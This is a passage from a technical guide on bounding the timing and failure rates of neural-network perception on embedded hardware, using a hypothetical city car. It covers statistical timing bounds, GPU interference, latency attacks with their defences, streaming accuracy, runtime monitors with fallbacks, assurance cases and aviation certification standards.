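3. Choose a threshold u that, for example, 5% of the runs exceed, and keep only those runs.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed u. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how quickly long times become rarer.
5. Check how well the curve fits, and repeat with other thresholds.
6. Calculate the time x that a run exceeds with the chosen probability p:

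x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((0.05/p)^ξ − 1)

If ξ is zero, the formula becomes u + σ × ln(0.05/p). With a threshold of 24 milliseconds and a scale of 0.5, the shape has this effect:

| Shape ξ | Exceeded once in 1,000 runs | Exceeded once in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 25.6 ms | 27.3 ms |
| 0 | 26.0 ms | 29.4 ms |
| 0.2 | 27.0 ms | 43.3 ms |
| 0.5 | 30.1 ms | 247 ms |

A test of 10,000 runs contains only about ten runs beyond the once-in-1,000 level, where the first three curves differ by at most 1.4 milliseconds. At the once-in-a-million level they differ by 16 milliseconds, so a small error in the shape parameter can become a large error in the bound. Negative, zero and positive shape parameters correspond to three families of distributions, and *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that assuming only one of them can produce unsafe estimates.

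*Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) points out that execution times often violate the method's assumptions. For example, *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) rejects six sets of fits because successive timings were correlated or the curve did not match the data. Each session had 1,000 timings, so a 5% threshold left only about 50 for the fit. In one set, the shape parameter ranged from 0.82 to 1.28. At 1 or more, the model's average time is infinite, which makes no sense for a program with a fixed amount of work.

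The fits in *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) were much better, with all shape parameters between −0.12 and −0.08 using 10,000 frames for each operating profile. The paper's main bound adds 5% to the time that 99.9% of runs stayed within. The one-in-a-million estimates were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds higher than this bound, so it does not reach that level of confidence. The paper claims only a high-confidence bound supported by the tested runs, not a proof.

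Some methods need even less information. The method in *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (Nan, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses only the mean and variance of the run times and allows occasional missed deadlines. This works for modest reliability targets. For any distribution, at most a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of runs can exceed the mean by k standard deviations or more. With a mean of 20 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, at most 5% of runs take longer than 28.7 milliseconds. But if only one run in a million may exceed the limit, the same rule gives a limit of about two seconds.

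An engineer also has to be careful when combining probabilities, because late results can cluster, as missed detections do. If 1 result in 1,000 is late, the chance of three late results in five is about 1 in 100 million with independent delays, but it could be closer to 1 in 1,000 if a slow processor delays several in a row. *Accelerating Probabilistic Response-Time Analysis* (2025) explains that a probabilistic WCET is meant to be pessimistic enough for analysts to treat runs as independent. A curve fitted to correlated timings may not be pessimistic enough for that.

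A curve fitted to measured execution times cannot predict the effect of a condition that was absent from the measurements. For example, if the processor halves its clock speed only when a second network is running, timing one network alone will not reveal the slowdown.

### Sharing a GPU

Such a drop in clock speed occurred in tests by Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. They compared three NVIDIA mechanisms that let several programs share a GPU:

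| Mechanism | What each program gets | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service | no reserved share | A100, Jetson Orin Nano and AGX |
| Multi-Instance GPU | its own computing units and memory | A100, a large general-purpose GPU |
| Green Contexts | its own computing units, but shared memory | Jetson Orin Nano and AGX |

The testers first looked for the highest rate at which each network could run without a late result. They raised the rate until at least one inference in a batch of 1,000 was late, then confirmed the next lower rate with three more batches. Even if the runs are independent, 3,000 on-time results show only, by the 3/n rule and with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will be late. At ten images a second, that could still mean a late result every 100 seconds on average.

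They then ran one network at its highest rate while a second program ran the same network at an increasing rate. On the A100, Multi-Instance GPU kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network, though a few appeared with a large one. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts did not isolate the programs well. Each program had its own computing units, but both shared a power supply. Two networks together drew about 20 watts, the most the board allows, and the clock speed dropped suddenly to about half its maximum.

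The team repeated the test on the Jetson Orin AGX, which has a higher power limit, with the same number of computing units per program and the clock fixed at the Nano's maximum. Late results became much rarer. A timing test should therefore record power and clock speed, and the board should run in the power mode it will use in the vehicle.

Partitioning also reduces speed. On the Nano, ConvNeXt Large, a large image classifier, processed 33 images a second with the whole GPU but 18 with half of it. The time allowed per image rose from 30 to 56 milliseconds. For the city car, that slowdown could be acceptable in exchange for more stable timing.

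### A processor designed for predictable timing

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents a processor that prevents most interference. Each core works only with its own private memory. A separate management core copies data between these memories and the main memory on a timetable that a compiler can calculate in advance. The private memories have two ports, so the copying does not slow down the cores. The timetable works only if data movement does not depend on the image. This is true of ordinary feed-forward networks, but not of networks that skip layers for easy images.

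The team built versions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores on a reprogrammable chip and had each multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times. The times varied very little, and the variation came from main memory. With eight cores, the calculation took 729 million cycles, or 4.33 seconds at the maximum clock speed of 168 MHz. With 16 cores, it took 548 million cycles, but congested wiring limited the clock to 118 MHz, so the time rose to 4.65 seconds.

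The prototype is slow. Its eight-core version performs about 250 million multiplications a second, so a detector that needs 8 billion per image would take about half a minute. A purpose-built chip could run much faster. Kirschner and colleagues have not yet run a complete network on the prototype, because the compiler that would create the timetable is still future work. The timetable must reserve enough time for the slowest possible access to main memory, so the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of that access time.

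### Comparing CPUs, GPUs and accelerators

CPUs are the easiest to analyse but usually the slowest. Nan and colleagues cite a time of about 0.8 seconds to run GoogLeNet on a Raspberry Pi. The Jetson Orin Nano's GPU ran ResNet18, which needs a similar amount of arithmetic, 127 times a second.

Dedicated accelerators contain circuits built for neural network arithmetic. Many follow a fixed sequence of operations, which should make their timing regular. But they often share main memory with the CPU, and any layer they don't support has to run on the CPU. An earlier paper from the MultiVic project, *Work-in-Progress* (2024), argues that the timing of both GPUs and accelerators is harder to analyse because designers optimise them for average speed.

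| Hardware | Speed | How well a team can bound its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple CPU, one core | lowest | static analysis, if a tool models the processor |
| CPU with several cores | higher if the network has parallel parts | static analysis plus an allowance for interference |
| Embedded GPU | high | mostly measurement and statistics |
| Dedicated accelerator | often high for supported layers | usually measurement, unless the maker discloses enough detail for static analysis |
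| MultiVic | low in the prototype | static timetable, with an assumed limit for main memory |

A sensible choice is the simplest hardware whose worst-case execution time bound meets the deadline. If only a GPU is fast enough, the team needs a larger timing margin and a runtime check that detects late results.

### Inputs that slow down a detector

Deliberately altered images can make post-processing much slower. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) showed that adding one fixed pattern to any image can make a detector produce many boxes for objects that don't exist. Their pattern largely preserves the real detections, so an accuracy check may not reveal it. *Overload* (2023) reported run times up to ten times as long on embedded computers.

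*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attack that raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. The total time on a desktop GPU rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because the network's own time did not change. The attack was easy to notice because the detector found only 18% of the original objects. A less obvious version preserved 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds.

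The review also describes an independent test of four such attacks on 15 versions of YOLO. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which network the vehicle uses. The testers measured how long seven types of hardware take to remove different numbers of boxes. They then calculated that the attacks could not exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if a GPU removes the boxes. On a CPU, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but stays under 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000. A delay of 500 milliseconds would still be five times the city car's limit.

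The best defence is to cap the number of boxes before the program compares them. Many detectors cap only the number that remain afterwards, when the slow work is already done. With a cap of 1,000 before the comparisons, the program makes at most 499,500 of them for any image. Testers can time this worst case by supplying 1,000 boxes that do not overlap, so that none are removed early. The result covers crowded streets as well as attacks. However, the cap may discard a real pedestrian with a low score, so the team has to repeat its accuracy tests in crowded scenes. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes another defence, training the detector to produce fewer false boxes.

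Some newer detectors do not need to remove overlapping boxes, but attacks on them can still slow the tracking program that runs next. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' own time changed by at most 1%, but the tracking program had to match many more objects from one image to the next. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, the total time with a common tracker rose by 9% to 47% and never exceeded 33 milliseconds. With changes of up to 32 levels, the total time with another tracker became 13.5 times as long, and the system missed every deadline. The attacker must know the network and be able to alter the image data directly.

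Capping the number of detections that reach the tracker restored most of the speed but also discarded detections of real objects. For one detector, a cap of ten reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1% but let through only 42% of the detections in normal images. A cap of 40 let through 97% but reduced the slowdown only to 7%.

Objects can also accumulate in the tracker, which keeps a lost object for 30 images in case it reappears. With ten new false objects in every image, the tracker could store about 300. The team should therefore start the tracker's timing test with 300 stored objects instead of an empty list.

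## Testing accuracy, timing and fallback together on the target

Suppose the city car's detector misses the pedestrian in 4.5% of images, independently from one image to the next, and a separate timing test shows that 4.5% of outputs are late. Either fault alone would make the car fail to confirm 1 pedestrian in 1,175, which is within its limit of 1 in 1,000, so both tests pass. In service, both faults occur, and 8.8% of images produce no usable detection. The car then fails to confirm 1 pedestrian in 168, about six times the limit.

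Separate tests can also miss conditions that make both problems worse, such as a crowded street.

### A correct box that arrives too late

Testers usually score a detected box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. A common pass mark is 50%.

Suppose a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second, and the network draws a perfect box. If the box reaches the brake software 200 milliseconds after the camera took the image, the pedestrian has moved 0.3 metres. The reported box and the true one share 0.2 metres of width and together cover 0.8 metres. If they are equally tall, the overlap is 25%, below the 50% needed for a match, so a correct detection counts as a miss. After 50 milliseconds, the pedestrian has moved 7.5 centimetres and the overlap is 74%. It falls below 50% after 111 milliseconds, or after 56 if the pedestrian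 runs at 3 metres per second, the fastest speed in the car's operational design domain (ODD).

The brake software uses each box until the next one arrives, so the box also gets older while in use. If each output takes 100 milliseconds and a new one arrives every 100 milliseconds, a box is 100 milliseconds old when it arrives and 200 milliseconds old when it is replaced. In that time, its overlap with the walking pedestrian drops from 54% to 25%.

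### Streaming accuracy

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a measure that includes this effect. At each time tᵢ for which the true answer yᵢ is known, the test takes ŷ(tᵢ), the latest output delivered before that time. It then applies the usual error measure L to all the pairs:

L_streaming = L( (y₁, ŷ(t₁)), (y₂, ŷ(t₂)), … )

Li and colleagues measured a detector this way on city driving video with 30 images a second, and its score fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Better scheduling, tracking and motion prediction raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited graphics processors raised it only to 20.3, so faster hardware alone would not have solved the problem.

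They also found that a system can sometimes deliver fresher results by waiting for the next image. Suppose an image arrives every 100 milliseconds and the network takes 160 milliseconds to process one. If the network always starts at once on the latest image, that image is 40 milliseconds old on average when processing starts, and the output in use is based on an image that is 280 milliseconds old on average. If the network instead waits for the next image before starting, the average age of the image behind the output falls to 260 milliseconds, even though the network processes fewer images.

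Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026), in *Bend the Clock*, measured the cost of a delay of 33 milliseconds for event cameras, which report changes in brightness instead of complete images. They then trained a detector called ChronoFuse to predict where objects would be when its output arrived:

| Recordings | Standard detector, no delay | Standard detector, 33 ms delay | ChronoFuse, 33 ms delay |
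|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 47.4 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Small drones | 46.8 | 26.9 | 45.0 |
| Birds and insects | 38.4 | 1.9 | 21.0 |

The driving average combines very different results for slow and fast objects. The delay lowered the score by 0.5 points for the slowest third and by 10.1 points for the fastest. The test also assumes a constant delay. On the desktop graphics card that Sen and colleagues used, the standard detector took 30 milliseconds on average, but a tenth of its runs took more than 37. *DaDe* (2022) warns that a detector trained to predict a fixed step ahead can fail when processing runs late.

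Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras. Its streaming score fell from 39.1% on a desktop graphics card to 29.9% on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, even though they retrained it for each computer's speed. Their own method, which predicts each object's path, reached 35.3% on the Jetson.

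However, that method delivered only 1.8 results a second there, so the city car travels 7.7 metres between results. Prediction can correct the position of a pedestrian the network has already detected, but it cannot reveal one who stepped out after the last image. A team should therefore use streaming accuracy alongside the deadline, and still count failures per encounter.

### Connecting the target to a simulated road

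In processor-in-the-loop testing, the deployed software runs on the target processor while a test computer supplies inputs and collects outputs. The test computer can wait for each answer, so this set-up suits accuracy checks and back-to-back comparisons. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the complete target computer receives data through its real connections and in real time, and its outputs affect what happens next. For the city car, one cycle works like this:

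1. The simulator calculates where the car and the pedestrian are, and generates the camera image.
2. An interface sends the image to the target over the same kind of link as the real camera.
3. The target runs the preparation code, the network, post-processing and the monitors, and sends a brake command.
4. The simulator keeps moving the car and the pedestrian in the meantime, and applies the command when it arrives.

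Many driving simulators pause in step 4 until the network has finished. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that Bench2Drive, a recent driving benchmark, therefore cannot show the effect of latency, and they developed a simulation method that can. A pausing simulator would give the same result even if the city car's network took 300 milliseconds per image, but on the road the car would travel 4.2 metres during each computation.

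When a network's outputs affect its later inputs, it can also fail in ways that recorded data cannot reveal. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone's network to imitate an expert program in simulated forests. On recorded flights, the median error of its speed commands was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 simulated missions. The network had learned to repeat its previous command, which is almost always right on the expert's recordings but does not correct the course once the drone drifts.

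The test loop can also include the physical machine. In *E2E-Fly* (2026), a real quadrotor flies in open space while a simulator generates the images its camera would record if there were obstacles around it. This tests the real motors and flight computer without risking a crash into a real obstacle. The images are still artificial, so the earlier doubts about simulated cameras still apply.

### Matching the clocks and keeping a log

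To measure latency across two computers, the team needs to synchronise the computers' clocks. Two quartz clocks whose rates differ by 20 parts per million drift apart by 72 milliseconds in an hour, which is most of the city car's 100-millisecond limit. The computers should therefore exchange timestamped messages throughout the test to correct the drift. The team can check the correction by sending the same electrical pulse to both computers and comparing the recorded times.

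A simulator connected to real hardware must also keep pace with it. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that when its simulator briefly slows down, a real car's message can coincide with a different simulated moment, so repeated runs may differ. For microcontrollers, *EmbedGym* (2026) avoids such problems by emulating the processor and pausing it whenever the emulated clock reaches a scheduled event. This makes tests repeatable to the millisecond on any computer, but the team still has to time the component on the real chip.

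Each image needs a sequence number and a capture time. The log should record when the image reaches the target, when each stage starts and ends, and when the brake software receives the result. It should also include the true positions, the detections, every alarm, dropped images, clock speed, temperature, power and memory use. Writing to storage can slow the component, so the team should keep the log in memory until the run ends.

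These timestamps are needed because a system can meet its required output rate and still take too long to process each image. The fruit-detection system in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) processed 30 images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, but each image took between 121 and 158 milliseconds to pass through. That output rate is three times what the city car requires, but the delay for each image exceeds the car's time limit.

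The log should also show whether old data is piling up. *ADPerf* (2025) measured lidar detection in Apollo at 116 milliseconds per scan, or 8.6 scans a second, while 20 arrived each second. After ten seconds at those rates, a system that kept every scan would be processing one that was 5.7 seconds old. The system in *Robot Object Detection and Tracking Based on Image–Point Cloud Instance Matching* prevents a backlog by keeping only the latest image in its queue, but the team must then count each dropped image as an image without a detection.

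### Load, heat, low power and bursts of data

The team should repeat the encounters under each condition that could slow the target down. For the city car, the tests could look like this:

| Condition | How to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Competing load | run all the vehicle's other programs, plus one that fills the processor and memory | late outputs, or a switch to a less accurate network |
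| Heat | run for two hours in air at 60°C | a falling clock speed |
| Low power | use the lowest permitted voltage and power mode | fewer active cores, restarts |
| Sensor burst | hold back five images, then deliver them together | old images processed as if they were new |

Measuring only latency under load can be misleading. The software in *RAMS* (2026) switches to smaller detectors as the load on a Jetson Orin rises. Average latency fell from about 10.4 milliseconds when the computer was idle to 3.4–4.1 milliseconds under heavy load, because the software used a smaller detector in at least 99% of the heavy-load runs. A timing test would show an improvement even though accuracy might have fallen.

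A lower power mode can turn off processor cores as well as reduce the clock speed. *EdgeVTP* (2026) includes tests of two Jetson boards at 5 to 20 watts, and on one of them the lower setting cut the active cores from six to two. Managing heat in software also takes time. *Lotus* (2024), which controls temperature and variations in latency, adds 8.5 milliseconds to each run. That is small for the slow detectors it manages, but it would use up a twelfth of the city car's limit.

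To test sensor bursts, testers should send the system raw data packets instead of finished arrays. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026), which concerns control systems for fusion experiments, explains that packets can arrive late, out of order or not at all. A test that starts with a complete, synchronised array skips the code that must handle these faults.

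### Stable outputs and missed deadlines in a medical-device experiment

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, April 2026) reports an experiment that measured output changes and timing together. It ran MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on the same Jetson Orin Nano Super using the GPU with 16-bit numbers and the CPU with 32-bit numbers. Each condition had ten trials of 500 images, and the assumed deadline was 100 milliseconds.

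An output counted as unstable if the probability of any class differed by more than 0.05 from its value without load. This check is stricter than accuracy, which changes only when the most probable class changes. The combined load used 75% of the processor and half the memory, with four Bluetooth connections and continuous disk writes.

| Condition | Unstable outputs | Average time | 99% of runs within |
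|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, no load | 0 | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Ordinary processor, 25% load | 0 | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Ordinary processor, combined load | 0 | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |
| Graphics processor, combined load | 0 | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |

The device would have passed an accuracy test under every condition. At 25% load, it would also have passed a test of average run time, although at least 1 run in 100 took more than 111 milliseconds. Swami therefore proposes that a device pass only if no output is unstable and 99% of runs meet the deadline. But at ten images a second, that rule still permits a late result every ten seconds on average, and it does not limit how many late results can occur in a row.

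The experiment shows clearly that a network's outputs can be stable but late, but it does not show that graphics processors are safe from interference. The two set-ups differ in software and precision as well as hardware, and the network was a general image classifier, not part of a medical device. Running up to four other programs on the graphics processor had no effect on the classifier, while Martín and colleagues found that two larger networks could halve the clock speed of a similar board. The classifier used the graphics processor only about a tenth of the time, which may explain the difference.

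### Monitors and the fallback

A runtime monitor for unfamiliar inputs gives each image a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score can be the error an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the image, or the distance between the network's internal values and those for the training images. Lee's drone uses the disagreement between five predictors trained for the same task, and it slows down and finally hovers as the disagreement grows.

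Checks for implausible outputs rely on physical limits. A pedestrian cannot move two metres sideways between two images 100 milliseconds apart, so a bounding box that moves that far is probably wrong. Such a check cannot detect a pedestrian for whom the network never outputs a box.

Engineers detect missed deadlines with a watchdog, a timer that each new output must reset. The watchdog should have its own clock so that it keeps running if the main computer freezes. Each output also needs a counter, because otherwise a faulty program that keeps resending its last result would appear to be on time.

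After an alarm, the system switches to a simpler controller that engineers can verify more thoroughly. This fallback takes over completely, unlike a Safety Net, which uses a table to correct known errors. In the city car, the fallback could limit speed and brake for any object that the radar detects on a collision course.

A fallback can be small. The neural controllers in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which balance a pole or fly a simple drone, use at most 7.5 kilobytes of program memory and 304 bytes of working memory on a microcontroller. The standard deviation of their run times is below 24 nanoseconds. But the code around a small network can take a large share of the run time. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), the whole control loop takes 138 microseconds, of which the network takes 93.

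A fallback that is already running also avoids a start-up delay. In the control system described in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), the conventional algorithm keeps running in the background while the neural network's result overwrites part of its output.

### Measuring what the protection achieves

The team can measure the monitor and the fallback as follows:

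1. Run the encounters on the target and use the true positions and times, not the monitor's score, to decide which ones the network would have failed.
2. Count a missed alarm for each of these failures in which no alarm came early enough for the fallback to act. Divide by the number of failures.
3. Count a false alarm for each encounter that the network would have handled correctly but the monitor interrupted. Divide by the number of such encounters.
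4. Cause faults at known times, for example by covering the lens or freezing the program, and measure how long it takes until the fallback's command reaches the brakes. Report the longest time.
5. Repeat the timing and memory tests with the monitor on and off. The difference is the monitor's own cost.

A monitor's missed-alarm rate is hard to measure when the network rarely fails. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of failures, the team needs 29 independent failures, all detected in time. If the network fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, finding 29 failures takes about 29,000 encounters. The team can inject faults to get more cases, but the result then applies only to those kinds of faults.

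Choosing the alarm threshold involves a trade-off, because the fallback can fail too. Suppose the network fails in 1 encounter in 200 and the fallback in 1 of every 50 it handles. In 100,000 encounters, three illustrative thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Network failures detected | False alarm rate | Missed alarms | Fallback failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 150 | 11 | 161 |
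| Medium | 85% | 0.5% | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 25 | 109 | 134 |

Without a monitor, there would be 500 failures. The car is allowed at most 100, so only the medium threshold is acceptable. The low threshold detects more of the network's failures, but it also sends the fallback almost 5,000 encounters that the network would have handled correctly.

The monitor must also fit into the time limit. The earlier measurements gave the component a limit of 81.6 milliseconds, including a 20% margin. A monitor that takes at most 15 milliseconds adds 18 milliseconds with the same margin, for a total of 99.6. Waiting for a second suspicious image would reduce false alarms but delay the switch by 100 milliseconds, and the car's time budget has only 170 milliseconds in reserve.

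Lee measured the overall effect of a protective layer on 180 simulated drone missions. The layer remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and changes commands that would bring the drone too close to them. With an improved version of the network, it raised the success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% and reduced crashes from 72.2% to 22.2%. But missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%, an increase that a test counting only crashes would have missed. The simulations ran on a cloud computer, and Lee has specified the hardware-in-the-loop tests but not yet run them.

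### A learned scheduler with a precomputed fallback

*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same principle to timing. The system runs several networks on six accelerators, and some jobs have hard deadlines while others have soft ones. Before the system starts, engineers compute a reference schedule that meets every hard deadline even if each job takes its worst-case execution time. Every 5 milliseconds while the system runs, a neural network proposes a schedule for the next stretch of time that also fits in soft jobs.

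A separate check accepts the proposal only if four conditions hold:

- The proposal respects the order of the steps and never runs two on one accelerator at once.
- Every hard job that it completes meets its deadline.
- It completes all the hard work that the reference schedule would have completed by then.
- No completed step finishes too late for the next one to start at its reference time.

If any condition fails, the system discards the soft jobs in the proposal and follows the reference schedule. For example, suppose the reference schedule finishes one layer of a braking network at 5 milliseconds, when the next layer starts. The check rejects a proposal that runs a soft job first and finishes the layer at 6 milliseconds.

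Blanco and colleagues proved that checking the learned scheduler's proposals preserves every hard deadline, however bad the proposals are. Without the check, the scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines. At ten results a second, one would be late every 50 seconds on average. With the check, no hard job was late, and under heavy demand the system met 81.4% of soft deadlines, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. Computing each proposal takes about 38 microseconds, less than 1% of the 5-millisecond period.

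However, the proof depends on correct worst-case times, so a job that exceeds its assumed limit could still miss its deadline. The experiments were simulations that used profiled run times.

### When the monitor fails along with the network

A runtime monitor may fail on the same inputs as the network it protects. This is a serious problem if both use the same camera or learned from the same images. Suppose the monitor, at its medium threshold, detects 85% of deliberately disturbed images but only 40% of the network's real failures, because many of those occur on images that look ordinary. The total then rises from 93 failures to 314. The monitor's detection rate therefore has to be measured on the network's own failures, not on disturbed images.

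The fallback can also share a weakness with the network. If it fails in 1 in 5 of the encounters where the network fails, instead of 1 in 50, the total rises from 93 to 170.

Lee's shield had a blind spot of this kind because it relied on the drone's own camera, which covers only 73°. In a pilot test of the first version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the shield was in control, and 8 of the 10 collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera. After Lee revised the shield, 6 of its 7 collisions were with obstacles in view.

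The objection applies much less to protection that uses different information from the network. Glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera does not affect radar, and neither a watchdog nor the scheduler's timing check uses the image. But these protections may share a power supply, circuit board or cooling system with the network. The team should therefore keep the monitors and the fallback running during the heat, load and low-power tests, and trigger an alarm at the worst moment of each test to check that the fallback still takes over in time.

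## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

The city car's team now has test results, proofs, timing bounds and measurements of the fallback. An assessor, who should be independent of the team, has to decide whether this evidence justifies putting the car on the road. No formula combines a proof about the fallback with a failure rate from thousands of encounters. Engineers therefore write an assurance case, often called a safety case, which links a safety claim to the evidence for it. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, describes the argument at the centre of an assurance case as "a structured description of how the evidence is sufficiently complete and comprehensive". The company proposes that the manufacturer submit one case for the vehicle and the operator another for its deployment.

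### A small assurance case

The main claim for the city car could be: "Within its operational design domain, the car fails to brake in time for at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who step into its lane, and it seldom brakes without reason." The table divides this into six sub-claims, using illustrative figures from the earlier examples:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirming a pedestrian within 650 ms leaves enough room to stop | time budget and braking calculation | the pedestrian steps out at least 30 m ahead, and the brakes reach 7 m/s² |
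| 2. The network, monitor and fallback together fail in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | 93 expected failures in 100,000 encounters | the monitor detects 85% of the network's failures |
| 3. The component finishes every image within 100 ms | slowest stage times plus a 20% margin, 99.6 ms in total | the tests came close to the slowest possible run |
| 4. The fallback brakes for every object that the radar reports on a collision course | proof covering all inputs | the radar reports the object |
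| 5. The installed network makes the same decisions as the tested one | back-to-back tests on the target | the compiler, libraries and settings stay the same |
| 6. The car seldom brakes without reason | false alarms counted on recorded drives | the recordings resemble real use |

The main claim needs all six sub-claims, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for weak evidence for another. The proof in row 4 covers every input to the fallback, but it doesn't help a pedestrian whom the radar never reports. Even if each sub-claim has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%.

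The assessor should also check what the main claim leaves out. A child who runs out 15 metres ahead is outside row 1, so the case does not cover that child. The hazard analysis has to explain why that is acceptable.

### Finding the weakest link

The weakest part of this case is the assumption in row 2 that the monitor detects 85% of the network's failures. The expected number of failures stays below the limit of 100 only if the monitor detects at least 84% of them.

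Suppose the monitor detects 85 of 100 real network failures, which would take about 20,000 encounters to collect at a failure rate of 1 in 200. With 95% confidence, the true detection rate could still be as low as 78%. At that rate, the expected total would be about 128 failures in 100,000 encounters, well over the limit of 100. Even if the team tested the whole system directly, it would need more than half a million encounters for a 50% chance of showing that a true rate of 93 failures in 100,000 is below the limit.

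The assessor should therefore reject this case and ask for a better design instead of more tests. Halving the network's failure rate would give an expected total of about 69, even if the monitor detects only 78% of failures.

Row 3 has a similar problem, because its total is only 0.4 milliseconds below the limit. A slightly slower driver update could invalidate it.

### What the aviation rules ask for

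DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level A has 71. The higher levels require engineers to trace requirements down to the code and measure structural coverage, neither of which works well for a neural network.

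In AMC 20-193, its guidance on multi-core processors, the European aviation regulator EASA asks developers to identify how programs on different cores can interfere with one another and to show that the software still meets its deadlines. The ACETONE study allowed for interference with a timing margin of unstated size, which would not be enough to meet this guidance.

EASA addresses the problem of tracing through learning assurance. Its definition, quoted by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, calls for planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The developer must check the quality of the data, test on independent data, and give a measurable limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. The developer must also show that converting the network for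 the aircraft has not degraded its behaviour. For now, EASA accepts only networks that finish learning before installation, and none at levels A or B.

The US regulator, the FAA, started with individual projects instead of general guidance. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, since the pilot makes the decision.

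A joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to bring the two approaches together. The August 2025 draft, summarised in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was due in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic concern from the FAA, that the draft focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished network. That concern is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a network that misses pedestrians at dusk.

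### NASA's runway-sign study

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, tests how far the existing rules can be applied to a YOLOv2 network that finds airport signs in camera images. The network's assurance level depends on its use: D for reading signs aloud to a pilot, C for braking automatically at a "do not enter" sign, and B or A for steering an aircraft without a pilot.

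The team generated about 1,000 images of four airports in a flight simulator and kept 500. They added about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% in the combined synthetic and real test images.

The study lists 11 development and verification objectives for level D:

| Objectives | What the team did |
|---|---|
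| Five on writing and checking requirements | treated the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review both |
| Code meets the requirements | tested the network on a PC |
| Code copes with abnormal inputs | tested poor light, poor visibility and text that isn't on a sign |
| Tests cover every requirement | sorted test images into folders by requirement and had colleagues review them |
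| Software architecture, loading onto the target computer, and compatibility with it | left these out, arguing that ordinary methods are sufficient |

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all the level D objectives. This conclusion is convincing for the reviews, but less so for the target computer. They required the network to process an image within 100 milliseconds, and a test on a PC cannot show whether an aircraft's computer would meet that limit. Converting the network to run on that computer can also change the network's decisions.

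The evidence for accuracy is also weaker than one might expect from the 99% figure. Even if each of the 50 real images showed one sign and the network found them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds more than 94.2% of signs, just short of the required 95%. The team later used the real images for further training, so these images can't serve as an independent test of the retrained network. The study's "precision" is the share of real signs that the network found, so a false detection beside a real sign would not lower the score.

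### Gaps above level D

From level C upward, Dmitriev and colleagues could not meet the objectives on structural coverage and low-level requirements, which describe software in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. They suggest four remedies, all of which still need evaluation:

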